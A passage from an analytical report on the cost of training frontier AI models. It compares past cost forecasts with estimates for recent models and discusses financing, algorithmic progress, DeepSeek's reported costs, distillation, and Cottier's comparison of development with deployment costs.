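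*AI and Compute* (2022), a report by Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, projected much steeper growth. They started from an older OpenAI finding that the compute for the largest runs was doubling every 3.4 months, or about 1.1 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year. Computing speed per dollar was growing by only about 0.08 OOM a year, so costs would rise about tenfold each year. On that trend, the largest run would cost $450 million at Google Cloud prices by the end of 2021 and as much as US GDP by about 2027. Lohn and Musser told Cottier that they meant the $450 million to show that the trend could not last, not to estimate what anyone had spent.

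Cottier and colleagues made a shorter projection in 2024. They took GPT-4's amortised cost of $40 million in March 2023 and their growth rate of 2.4 times a year:

$40 million × 2.4^3.8 ≈ $1.1 billion by the start of 2027.

By contrast, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had said that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single training run in 2024, and up to $10 billion within the next two years.

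| Forecast | Starting cost | Growth (OOM a year) | End point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | $1 billion in 2025 | 0.15 | $100 billion by 2040 |
| Lohn and Musser, 2022 | $450 million at the end of 2021 | 1.0 | US GDP by about 2027 |
| Cottier's trend, 2023 | $3.27 million in mid-2022 | 0.49 | $233 billion in 2032 |
| Cottier's best guess, 2023 | $380 million at the start of 2025 | 0.2 | $233 billion in 2040 |
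| Cottier and colleagues, 2024 | $40 million in March 2023 | 0.38 | $1 billion by the start of 2027 |
| Amodei, 2024 | Close to $1 billion in 2024 | Up to 0.5 | $10 billion by 2026 |

### Comparing the forecasts with GPT-4.5 and Grok 4

Cottier and Cotra both used 2020 dollars. US consumer prices rose by about a quarter between 2020 and 2025, so in 2025 dollars Cottier's best guess is about $470 million and Cotra's figure is about $1.2 billion.

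The best match for the start of 2025 is GPT-4.5, which cost an estimated $390 million at rental prices, or perhaps $200 million for a developer that owned its chips. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, released in July 2025, cost $490 million.

| Forecast, in 2025 dollars | Date | Best available estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cottier's trend: $75 million | Start of 2025 | GPT-4.5: $200 million to $390 million | Too low by a factor of 3 to 5 |
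| Cottier's best guess: $470 million | Start of 2025 | GPT-4.5: $200 million to $390 million | Too high by a factor of 1.2 to 2.4 |
| Cotra: $1.2 billion | 2025 | Grok 4: $490 million | Too high by a factor of 2.5 |
| Amodei: about $1 billion | 2024 | GPT-4.5: $390 million | Too high by a factor of 2.6 |
| 2024 trend: $325 million | July 2025 | Grok 4: $490 million | Too low by a factor of 1.5 |
| 2024 trend: $780 million | July 2026 | Record in Epoch AI's database: about $420 million | Too high by a factor of 1.9 |

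Most of these errors are no larger than the uncertainty in the estimates. GPT-4.5 could plausibly have cost anywhere from $200 million to $750 million at rental prices, so Cottier's best guess could be almost exactly right. His uncorrected trend was clearly less accurate.

Lohn and Musser's figure of $450 million for 2021 was far too high. Stanford HAI estimates that renting the hardware to train Megatron-Turing NLG, a model that came out that October, would have cost $6 million, one seventy-fifth as much.

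Amodei may have known about a training run that outsiders didn't know about. According to Epoch AI, about 90% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024 went to work other than the final runs of released models. That money could have paid for a large run that never led to a product, but there is no public evidence of one. His $10 billion figure looks much too high, because Epoch AI puts Anthropic's whole computing bill for the third quarter of 2026 slightly below that.

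The forecast of $1 billion by the start of 2027 will soon be tested. The July 2026 record in Poleg's chart, about $400 million in 2023 dollars, implies that costs have grown 2.0 times a year since GPT-4, which is at the bottom of the 90% interval that Cottier and colleagues gave for their trend. To meet the forecast, a developer would have to announce within six months a model that cost two and a half times the record. A developer could also pass $1 billion without outsiders being able to tell.

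### Was Cottier's growth rate too low?

Cottier's slow rate of 0.2 OOM a year was far too low for the years just before 2025. The estimated cost at rental prices rose from $12 million for PaLM in April 2022 to $390 million for GPT-4.5 in February 2025. This is about 0.53 OOM a year, close to the 0.49 he had found for systems of all sizes. The trend he fitted to large-scale systems predicted a cost of $80 million by 2030, with an upper limit of $700 million. GPT-4 may have reached $80 million at rental prices in 2023, and Grok 4 cost far more than that two years later.

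His $380 million figure was close because he did not apply the slow rate to the years before 2025. Applying his unrounded large-scale rate of about 0.24 orders of magnitude a year from Minerva onward would have given only about $13 million, and even a fourfold correction would have brought that to no more than about $50 million.

Since the start of his forecast period, however, training costs appear to have grown more slowly than he expected. At 0.2 OOM a year, his best guess of $470 million would have grown to about $950 million by July 2026, in 2025 dollars. The highest known cost was less than half of that and had barely risen since Grok 4. But eighteen months is a short test of a forecast that runs to 2040, and both his starting figure and the highest known cost are uncertain by a factor of two or more.

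The 2040 date is still plausible. Cottier's ceiling is about $280 billion in 2025 dollars, or about 630 times the July 2026 record. Costs would need to multiply by about 1.6 each year to reach it in 2040. If they multiplied by 2.4 each year, they would reach it in about 2034.

### Why Epoch AI now reports faster growth

Epoch AI's dashboard, updated in November 2026, lists training cost as growing 3.5-fold a year, or 0.54 orders of magnitude. This is consistent with the dashboard's fivefold yearly growth in training compute, because dividing 5 by the 1.49-fold yearly gain in chip performance per dollar gives about 3.4.

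| Measure of cost | Period | Growth per year | Growth (OOM a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amortised cost of frontier models | 2016 to 2023 | 2.4 times | 0.38 |
| The same, without models trained on TPUs | 2016 to 2023 | 3.0 times | 0.47 |
| Epoch AI's current figure for training cost | Since 2020 | 3.5 times | 0.54 |
| Most expensive known model | GPT-4 to July 2026 | 2.0 times | 0.30 |
| Hardware of the leading AI supercomputers | 2019 to early 2025 | 1.9 times | 0.28 |

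The gap between 2.4 and 3.5 probably comes mostly from the choice of models and dates. The older trend begins in 2016, so it includes AlphaGo Zero, which flattens it. A trend that starts in 2020 and follows language models leaves out AlphaGo Zero and the slow years after it. It also includes newer models, such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 4.

The higher rate is a poor guide to the record cost. Applied to GPT-4, it would put the most expensive model at about $2.6 billion in July 2026, more than six times the known figure. GPT-4 was unusually expensive for its time, and a trend through several leading models can rise steeply while the record rises more slowly. The trend also depends mainly on older releases. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) acknowledges that data on the training compute of closed models is limited after early 2025.

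### Why supercomputers grew more slowly in price

In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) fitted trends to 57 of the machines on which developers train these models, each among the world's ten fastest AI supercomputers when it began operating. From 2019 to early 2025, computing speed grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, with the number of chips and the speed of each chip both growing by a factor of 1.6. Hardware costs grew by a factor of only 1.9 a year.

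Part of the reason is that training runs became longer, which raises the amortised cost of a run but not the price of the machine. Pilz and colleagues estimate that training time grew 1.4 times a year, and multiplying 1.9 by that figure gives about 2.7. Cottier and colleagues used 1.2 times a year, which gives about 2.3. The observed growth of 2.4 times a year lies between the two. Pilz and colleagues also point to rising staff costs, but these cannot explain the difference because the 2.4 figure covers only hardware and electricity.

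The trend also depends on which machines are in the sample. In 2019, the leading machine was Summit, a US government supercomputer for scientific research that cost about $200 million. Including machines like this makes the trend start high, as including AlphaGo Zero does for training costs. Companies later built larger systems for AI, and the speed of the leading company-owned machines grew by a factor of 2.7 a year, compared with 1.9 for public ones. This may be why Cottier and colleagues found faster growth, a factor of 2.5 a year, in the purchase price of the clusters that trained frontier models.

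Pilz and colleagues extended the trend from xAI's Colossus, which had about $7 billion of hardware in March 2025:

$7 billion × 1.9^5.25 ≈ $200 billion by June 2030.

That machine would have 2 million chips and need 9 gigawatts of power. An earlier Epoch AI projection, which Fortune (2024) published, had a median of $140 billion by 2030 for the hardware used to train the most expensive model. That figure must be close to a purchase price, since the 2.4 trend gives an amortised cost of only $15 billion to $37 billion in 2030. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, called the projection "a naive extrapolation based on historical data".

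Leading supercomputers have so far grown faster than Pilz and colleagues expected. They projected that the leading supercomputer would have the speed of 500,000 H100s in June 2026 and 1 million a year later. By November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Colossus 2 in Memphis had the capacity of 1.5 million, though the two sources may convert newer chips into H100s differently. A shortage of hardware is therefore unlikely to be why the record cost of a training run has stalled.

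### What could slow or sustain spending

Developers could also pay for runs that cost much more than the known record. OpenAI spent about $6.8 billion on computing in 2024, including both research and serving users, and about 7% of it went to final runs. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. If the same share went to final runs, they would cost about $3.7 billion, enough for several runs the size of Grok 4's or one far larger run. The record has not risen, which suggests that developers have found better uses for the money, such as experiments, further training of smaller models and serving customers.

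Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the largest cloud and internet companies will make capital investments of $770 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that five such companies were on course, by the third quarter, to invest more than the cash their businesses bring in. They would then have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to keep building at that pace.

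Whether lenders will cover the difference is in dispute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute, and uses Anthropic as a test case. Anthropic announced a plan in November 2025 to invest $50 billion in computing infrastructure, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Investors have since provided or committed nearly $50 billion in debt for the project, with about $34.5 billion for Google's TPU systems and $15.2 billion for five data centres.

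Much of this lending relied on the credit of larger companies. The chip company Broadcom promised to cover losses on $30 billion of the TPU debt if Anthropic stopped paying, and Google gave similar support for the data centres. Investors accepted 5.75% interest on most of the protected TPU debt but wanted 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that Broadcom did not protect and that would be repaid last in a default. The case shows that a fast-growing developer can borrow far more than its yearly revenue, as long as a supplier shares the risk. It is weaker evidence on whether Broadcom and Google could back loans many times larger.

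The Information, by contrast, describes capital, rather than computing equipment, as the main bottleneck. It cites an estimate from NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, and a McKinsey projection that demand for data centres could reach 156 gigawatts by 2030. Together these imply an investment of about $7 trillion. Both views could be right, since Epoch AI's argument is about the near term and The Information's figures run to 2030.

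Pilz and colleagues expected electricity to become the main constraint. In early 2025, no known data-centre campus used more than a gigawatt. If the trend they found continues, a single site would need nine gigawatts by 2030, about the output of nine nuclear reactors. Getting that much power to one place is a bigger problem than the total supply, since AI data centres worldwide already had 29.6 gigawatts of capacity, according to Stanford HAI's 2026 report. Developers can get around this by splitting a training run across several sites, as OpenAI reportedly did for GPT-4.5.

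Time also limits how fast training costs can grow. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so investors must commit money long before they know how useful the next generation of models will be. Epoch AI argues that longer waits and uncertain returns will discourage them from paying for a huge expansion all at once. Longer training runs cannot keep pushing up costs either. If their length kept growing by a factor of 1.4 a year, the largest run in 2030 would last 16 months, which Pilz and colleagues consider longer than is worthwhile.

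Revenue is the strongest reason to expect spending to continue. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to more than $40 billion a year later. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, and Epoch AI puts it above $47 billion by May 2026. Revenue on this scale can pay for computing directly, and it makes lenders more willing to lend the rest.

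The leading developers cannot outgrow the rest of the industry forever. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, measured by computing power. If they started with 20% and quadrupled their computing power each year while the world total tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. After that, they could keep quadrupling only if the whole industry more than doubled its investment every year, from nearly $1 trillion already. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth. Otherwise, computing power would still increase as companies added more and better chips, but more slowly.

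## The cost of matching or adapting a model that already exists

Developers trying to build the most capable model yet spend the most. A team that only wants to match an existing model usually pays much less. By the time it starts, chips offer more speed per dollar, and better algorithms and training data have cut the compute it needs. Published methods and free software save it engineering work. It also knows the goal is reachable, so it should waste less on failed experiments.

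### Copying GPT-3

In December 2022, Cottier studied how other developers had caught up with GPT-3. He found only one successful attempt to copy it, Meta's OPT-175B, which came out 23 months after the original. Within seven months, DeepMind had trained Gopher, which was better than GPT-3 but not a copy of it. The ranges below are Cottier's 90% intervals.

| | GPT-3 (May 2020) | OPT-175B (May 2022) |
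|---|---|---|
| Final training run | $12 million ($5 million to $33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5 million to $2.3 million) |
| All compute, including experiments | $49 million ($15 million to $130 million) | $6 million ($4 million to $10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Length of project | 92 days | 78 days |

Cottier attributed the sevenfold fall in the cost of the final run mainly to newer chips. OPT-175B trained on A100s, which have 2.5 times the peak speed of GPT-3's V100s and rented for about the same price when he wrote. But the sevenfold figure uses a high estimate of $12 million for GPT-3's run. At Li's rental price, that run would have cost $5.3 million, about three times as much as OPT-175B's.

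Meta is rich and has experienced engineers, so Cottier also estimated what an average team would have needed to spend by May 2022. He started from OPT-175B's $1.7 million and worked out a good case and a bad one. In the good case, a team with its own chips reaches 50% utilisation and finishes in one uninterrupted run, for $0.5 million. In the bad case, a team renting at full price reaches 20% utilisation and loses half its compute to restarts, for $8.1 million. He combined these figures into an estimate of $2.6 million for the final run.

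Cottier's estimate of the total compute cost, including experiments and failed runs, was about $13 million, with a 90% interval of $4 million to $36 million. He assumed that the total was five times the cost of the final run, compared with about three times for OpenAI and Meta. A researcher at an AI company had told him that a team learning from scratch might need ten times as much compute for its investigations as for the final run. Five is a reasonable guess for an average team, but Cottier had little data to base it on.

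A more skilled team can spend less. Cottier estimated that a leading developer could have copied GPT-3 for about $2 million, including preliminary work, while four people with a combined two years of experience would have needed about $10 million. Free software also helps less experienced teams. Meta and BigScience both used Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's code for training a large model across many chips.

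A cheaper recipe was already available by then. In March 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's loss (its average error in predicting the next token) from its size and the amount of training data. Cottier used this one, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

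For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the term for size is 0.06 and the term for data is 0.25, which gives a loss of about 2.00. Most of the avoidable error came from too little text. Cottier looked for the cheapest combination with the same loss and found a model with 15 billion parameters and 1.17 trillion tokens:

6 × 15 billion × 1.17 trillion ≈ 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP.

A smaller model trained with the recipe DeepMind used for Chinchilla could match GPT-3's loss with a third of GPT-3's training compute. Cottier estimated that the final training run would cost $290,000 on owned chips or $960,000 on rented ones. The smaller model would also be cheaper to use. Models with the same loss can still differ on particular tasks, but the saving was real, because Chinchilla clearly outperformed DeepMind's earlier model Gopher with the same amount of compute.

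### How fast the compute requirement falls

Researchers use the term algorithmic progress for this kind of saving, a fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of about 10 each year, with an 80% chance that the factor is between 2 and 50. Combined with the yearly gain in chip performance per dollar, this would cut the cost of reaching the same ability by a factor of about 15 each year, with a range of 3 to 75.

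Other estimates differ just as much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a factor of 2 to 6 per year, based on a 2024 study. In 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei guessed a factor of about 4 per year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gets a factor of about 3 per year from the falling prices of open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. However, those are prices for running models, which may fall more slowly than the cost of training them.

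The highest estimate, about 60-fold a year, comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. MIRI tracked the least compute any model had used to reach each level of ability. This is close to what a developer trying to match an existing model wants to know, but the estimate depends on a small number of models.

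Comparing just two models can overstate the pace of progress, as data from Epoch AI shows. Grok 4 scores 147.4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model released six months later, scores 148.2 and used about 1/86 as much training compute. Most of that gap in compute reflects differences between developers rather than six months of new ideas, because Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, released in the same month as Grok 4, scores 145.8 and used even less compute than Kimi K2.5.

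Better data probably accounts for much of the progress. Epoch AI points to carefully filtered web text, artificial text and training on the outputs of stronger models. Some improvements in algorithms also work better at larger scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gain between 2017 and 2023 to two such changes. The first is the switch from older networks called LSTMs to transformers, the design behind today's language models. The second is the balance between model size and data that Hoffmann and colleagues proposed.

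In its experiments, a transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. These runs were millions of times smaller than those of real models, so the advantage may not keep growing with scale. If it does, a follower with only a few chips will save less than the average rate suggests.

### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

The best-known cheap follower is the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) prices training at $2 for each hour on an H800.

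| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Further training on long texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek's chip-hour figure is plausible. Pre-training the model, which has 37 billion active parameters, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which implies that the chips ran at 35% of the H800's usual peak speed. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) independently predicts about 2.5 million chip-hours from general formulas. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) gives 30.84 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model of similar or lower ability. Llama took 11 times as many chip-hours as DeepSeek's model and uses 11 times as many parameters for each token, so DeepSeek's main saving seems to come from its mixture-of-experts design.

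The total excludes what DeepSeek calls "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". An ablation experiment removes or changes one part of a design to see how much it matters. If DeepSeek's experiments were as extensive as those for GPT-4 or Olmo 3, computing for the whole project would have cost about $12 million to $31 million, not including staff. The total also does not show the cost of owning the 2,048 chips. At about $35,000 per chip, roughly the per-chip cost of xAI's Colossus, the cluster would be worth around $70 million.

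DeepSeek then turned the base model into R1, a reasoning model it released in January 2025. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company first used reinforcement learning to train a version called R1-Zero, rewarding it mainly for correct answers to mathematics, coding and logic problems. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. DeepSeek fixed this by training R1 first on readable examples and then with more reinforcement learning.

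Training R1-Zero took 101,000 chip-hours, producing the examples took 5,000, and training R1 itself took 41,000, for a total of $294,000 at $2 an hour. This excludes the base model and earlier experiments on a smaller model. Adding the base model brings the total to about $5.9 million. The $10,000 figure for DeepSeek-V3's post-training is also incomplete. DeepSeek used an earlier model in the R1 series to improve V3's reasoning, and the 5,000 chip-hours behind that figure are probably too few to include training that model.

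### The dispute over DeepSeek's numbers

R1's release caused technology shares to fall sharply. Investors worried that cheaper systems could threaten leaders such as NVIDIA, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. Some people doubted DeepSeek's figures, and The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports outside estimates for V3 ranging from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars. Such totals could be right for all of DeepSeek's hardware and research, but they seem too high for the final run alone, because the chip-hours fit the size of the model well.

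A second complaint was that DeepSeek had saved money by training R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek denied copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, but acknowledged that its base model was trained on web pages, which contain AI-written text. Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face engineer who reviewed the R1 paper, could not rule out copying but thought it was probably unnecessary, because other groups had good results with DeepSeek's published method.

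Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* describes DeepSeek's innovations as part of an existing trend in which models become three times cheaper to develop each year. On that view, a capable follower should be expected to have low costs, and DeepSeek's low cost is little evidence of whether American developers had wasted money at the frontier. DeepSeek's chief executive said that bans on shipments of advanced chips were the company's problem, and that money never had been.

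### Distillation and fine-tuning

In distillation, a developer collects a strong model's answers, often with the reasoning written out, and trains a weaker model to reproduce them. The weaker model learns from finished solutions without repeating the trial and error that produced them. In an early example that Epoch AI describes, DistilBERT kept 97% of the original model's ability and took 3% as much compute to train.

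DeepSeek distilled R1 into six open models from Alibaba and Meta, with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters, by fine-tuning them on 800,000 examples. The company had spent $10,000 creating R1's training examples, including these. It did not publish the cost of the fine-tuning, but a rough upper limit for the 32-billion-parameter model is $21,000. This assumes that every example had the maximum length of 32,768 tokens and that the model went through them all three times. By the factor-of-six rule, that would take 1.5 × 10²² FLOP, or about 10,600 H800-hours at 40% utilisation.

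These costs are low because someone else has already paid to train the stronger model. Owners of closed models may object when a competitor uses them this way. Denain and Wu report that Anthropic said MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its model Claude for distillation.

Fine-tuning open weights can be even cheaper when the goal is narrow. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) describes spending about $1,700 to train a model that researches questions and writes up its findings. The developers spent $180 on API calls and used 3 chip-hours for training on examples and 750 for reinforcement learning. A similar earlier project, DR Tulu, cost more than $30,000. *DEEPRUBRIC* attributes the saving to more detailed feedback on each answer, which let the model finish training in 140 steps instead of 1,900.

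Larger adaptations take more computing time. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists 76,160 chip-hours for adapting a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to Southeast Asian languages. Training Apertus, a model of the same size, from scratch took about 6 million chip-hours, roughly 80 times as many. The table also includes a small research model from *Glasseek* (2026) and a distilled DeepSeek model that was trained further to make DeepScaleR. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the cost of DeepScaleR.

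| Project | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| *DEEPRUBRIC* | 753 | $1,700 |
| *Glasseek*, from Qwen3.5-9B | 1,776 | About $3,600 at $2 an hour |
| DeepScaleR | 3,800 | $4,500 |
| Southeast Asian version of Llama 70B | 76,160 | About $150,000 at $2 an hour |
| DeepSeek-R1, from DeepSeek-V3 | 147,000 | $294,000 |

A team that still has to work out its method should budget for more than the final run, which can account for less than a tenth of the total computing cost, as it did for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning.

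### Whether followers save on experiments

If followers can skip most experiments, they should spend a larger share of their research computing on final training runs. Denain and Wu tested this using their data on MiniMax and Z.ai, two companies that trail the frontier. MiniMax's share was higher than OpenAI's, as expected, but Z.ai's was about the same as OpenAI's. They considered the result inconclusive because it covered only three companies, with wide uncertainty about each.

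Evidence from individual projects is also inconclusive. EleutherAI, an independent research group that had set out to copy GPT-3, spent only about a third of its compute for GPT-NeoX-20B on preliminary work. One of its leading contributors told Cottier that this was exceptional, because the team had already trained similar models and had probably been a bit lucky. The Olmo 3 team could also draw on years of published research, but it spent most of its chip-hours on experiments.

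The share is an imperfect test because a follower can use much less compute without changing it. If a company cuts the compute for both its final run and its experiments to a tenth, each still takes the same share of the total. Followers also benefit from other developers' experiments, which don't count toward their own compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among those that took significant resources to develop, the compute required doubled each year. A team that adopts a published method doesn't have to repeat that development, though it may still need experiments to make the method work in its own model.

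### How far open models trail the frontier

People who can wait a few months may not need to train a model. Since January 2026, the most capable open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, according to Epoch AI. The difference in ability is about the same as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The largest open models need expensive servers, so the four-month figure does not apply to models that run on ordinary computers.

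Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the best models that could run on a single gaming card, such as NVIDIA's RTX 5090, trailed the frontier by 6 to 12 months. The RTX 5090 cost less than $2,500 at the time. Epoch AI then put the lag for open models of any size at 5 to 22 months. That lag has since shrunk, and the lag for models that run on a gaming card may have too. But developers are more likely to tune small models than large ones for particular tests, so small models may be further behind in everyday use than their scores suggest.

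## Cottier's comparison of building a model with running one

Someone who downloads an open model avoids the cost of training it but still has to pay for the chips that run it. Cottier estimated the cost of running models the size of GPT-3 in *GPT-3-like models are now much easier to access and deploy than to develop* (December 2022). He concluded that even a very large deployment would cost about a fifth as much as developing the model. Two months later he decided this was wrong for the most successful models, but he kept most of the accompanying policy advice.

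OpenAI had never released GPT-3's weights, but by mid-2022 there were two close substitutes, Meta's OPT-175B and BigScience's BLOOM. Cottier estimated that both scored about two percentage points below GPT-3 on standard tests. Anyone could download BLOOM, but Meta gave OPT-175B's weights only to researchers who applied, and Cottier thought about 1,000 people would qualify.

### Renting a server or paying by the word

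BLOOM's weights take up 329 gigabytes, so they fit on one server with eight A100 chips and 640 gigabytes of memory. Lambda rented out such a server for $10 an hour to customers who committed to three months. Cottier estimated that it could generate 200 million tokens a day, or about 150 million English words, for $240. OpenAI charged $0.02 for 1,000 tokens (about 750 words) from its largest GPT-3 model, so the same amount of text would cost

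150 million ÷ 750 × $0.02 = $4,000.

The API price is 17 times as high, but it includes OpenAI's margin, and customers pay only for the words they use. The server costs $240 a day even when idle. Since $240 buys 9 million words through the API, renting the server is cheaper only for someone who needs more than that every day. The server also requires a three-month commitment, so the smallest possible purchase is about $22,000.

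Cottier's figure for the server's speed is probably optimistic. At two operations per parameter per token, generating 200 million tokens (150 million words) takes about 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, a third of what the eight chips could do in a day at peak speed. That level of utilisation is normal for training, but chips often spend more time waiting for data from memory when they generate text. At 10% utilisation, the same text would cost about $780, still a fifth of the API price.

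### From one server to the largest deployment

Cottier wanted to know how much someone might spend on running such a model at a very large scale. He defined the "largest viable deployment" as the deployment with the most output that someone could already carry out and would find worth the cost, whether or not it made money. He worked out the cost of two examples.

One of Cottier's examples was a disinformation campaign that produces as much text as 1% of Twitter, or 6.7 million of the 670 million tweets he estimated were posted each day. Running BLOOM for this would cost about $450 a day. In 2021, Buchanan and colleagues had estimated that a similar campaign would cost tens of millions of dollars a year, roughly 100 times as much. Cottier attributed a factor of about 12 to their older chips and a number format that uses twice the memory, but he could not fully explain the rest.

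The other example was a coding assistant that makes a million programmers between 1% and 10% more productive. Cottier's estimate of $2 million a year comes to $2 a year per programmer. At BLOOM's price, that pays for about 3,400 words a day for each programmer.

| Use of a GPT-3-sized model | Cost of computing | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million words, BLOOM on a rented server | $240 | None published |
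| 150 million words, OpenAI's API | $4,000 | None published |
| 1% of Twitter's volume for a year, BLOOM | $160,000 | $88,000 to $260,000 |
| 1% of Twitter's volume for a year, OpenAI's API | $1.9 million | $1.4 million to $2.4 million |
| Assisting a million programmers for a year | $2 million | $260,000 to $8.4 million |
| Largest viable deployment | $2.6 million | $950,000 to $6.2 million |

Cottier combined the cost estimates for the BLOOM campaign and the coding assistant in a random simulation, which gave a cost of $1.3 million. He put this at 12% of the $13 million he had estimated for copying GPT-3, with a 90% interval of 1.3% to 56%.

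He then looked for outside evidence and found two estimates that inference makes up 80 to 90% of the cost of machine learning. At those shares, running a model would cost four to nine times as much as training it. *Great Power, Great Responsibility* (2022) attributes the estimates to NVIDIA and Amazon, which both sell computing for inference. Cottier thought the sources gave no clear evidence and had a reason to exaggerate, so he adjusted his figure only slightly, from 12% to 20%, with an interval of 10 to 68%.

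The 20% figure depends mostly on how much people use the model. Serving ten million programmers would have cost $20 million a year, more than all of development. Serving a million programmers who each used ten times as many words would have cost the same. Cottier also counted only one year of use.

The result also depends on whether development includes experiments and failed runs, as the $13 million figure does. The final run alone would cost $2.6 million, the same as his largest deployment.

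The 20% also excludes staff costs. Cottier put them at $500,000 for the coding assistant, assuming 20 people would work for three months at $100,000 a year each. At $330,000 a year, the median pay he and his colleagues used in 2024, the same team would cost $1.65 million, almost as much as the computing. A service that a million people use all year would probably need engineers for longer than three months.

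### How many people could run BLOOM

Cottier also estimated that about 5,000 people in the world had the skills to run BLOOM on their own server. He assumed that a computer science graduate in the top 1%, who had taken a course in language processing, would need three months of full-time work to do this. He started with the roughly two million computer science graduates in the US workforce and scaled that up by population to about 48 million worldwide. He then took the top 1% and assumed that 1% of those knew enough about machine learning.

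His 90% interval ran from 100 to 45,000 people. The lower end is a little above the 73 infrastructure engineers he counted in his case studies of similar models. For the upper end, he assumed that people had downloaded BLOOM 15,000 times a month for three months.

One commenter thought the estimate was far too low. He had run Galactica-120B, a model about two thirds the size of BLOOM, in about five hours for $10, using Hugging Face software that also works with BLOOM. He added that far fewer people would actually want to run such a model.

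Cottier acknowledged that he might have overstated the task's difficulty. He had not tried it himself, and he had lowered an earlier estimate after an objection from someone at an AI company who did not work directly on machine learning. The commenter's experience is better evidence than a chain of guessed percentages, at least for running a model for a few hours. Keeping a service running for thousands of users takes more skill.

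Money was also a smaller obstacle than Cottier suggested. He thought only tens to hundreds of individuals could afford about $90,000 for a year on one server, but the commenter pointed out that many software engineers earn $190,000 or $300,000 after tax. Most people didn't need a server, because anyone with an email address could try BLOOM on Hugging Face's website.

### The correction of February 2023

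On 25 February 2023, Cottier added a correction to the post. He now believed that companies use much more computing to deploy the largest and most commercially successful language models than to develop them. He thought the costs in his two scenarios might still be fairly accurate, but that he had greatly underestimated how large deployments could become.

Part of his new evidence came from Facebook's parent company, Meta. Wu, Raghavendra and colleagues report in *Sustainable AI* that Meta divided the power capacity of its AI systems roughly 10:20:70 between experiments, training and inference. Inference therefore had 2.3 times as much as the other two combined. Power capacity is the electricity supply that a company sets aside for its machines, so the ratio does not directly measure computing or cost. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026) repeats the ratio as a split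 of electricity consumption. It points out that the ratio covers recommendation models as well as language models and varies greatly by application.

Wu and colleagues also report that inference produced 65% of the carbon emissions from the language model Meta used for translation, and training produced 35%. For five models that recommend and rank content, the split was about even. Meta retrained its translation models every week and its search models every hour, which raises the share for training. Inference could produce a much higher share of the emissions from a chatbot that a developer trains once and then runs for a year.

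Google's split between training and inference was more even. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, measured the company's energy use for machine learning in one week of April in 2019, 2020 and 2021. Each year, about three fifths went to inference and two fifths to training. The total included research, development and testing, so some of the training energy went into models that Google never deployed.

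These two splits are good evidence that inference can exceed training across a large company. But they put inference at only 1.5 to 2.3 times training, mostly for services other than chatbots, so they don't establish that it is "much larger" for a successful language model. Cottier's third source, a SemiAnalysis article, gave a more direct comparison, estimating that running ChatGPT cost more each week than training it had. Companies have since published accounts that allow a better comparison.

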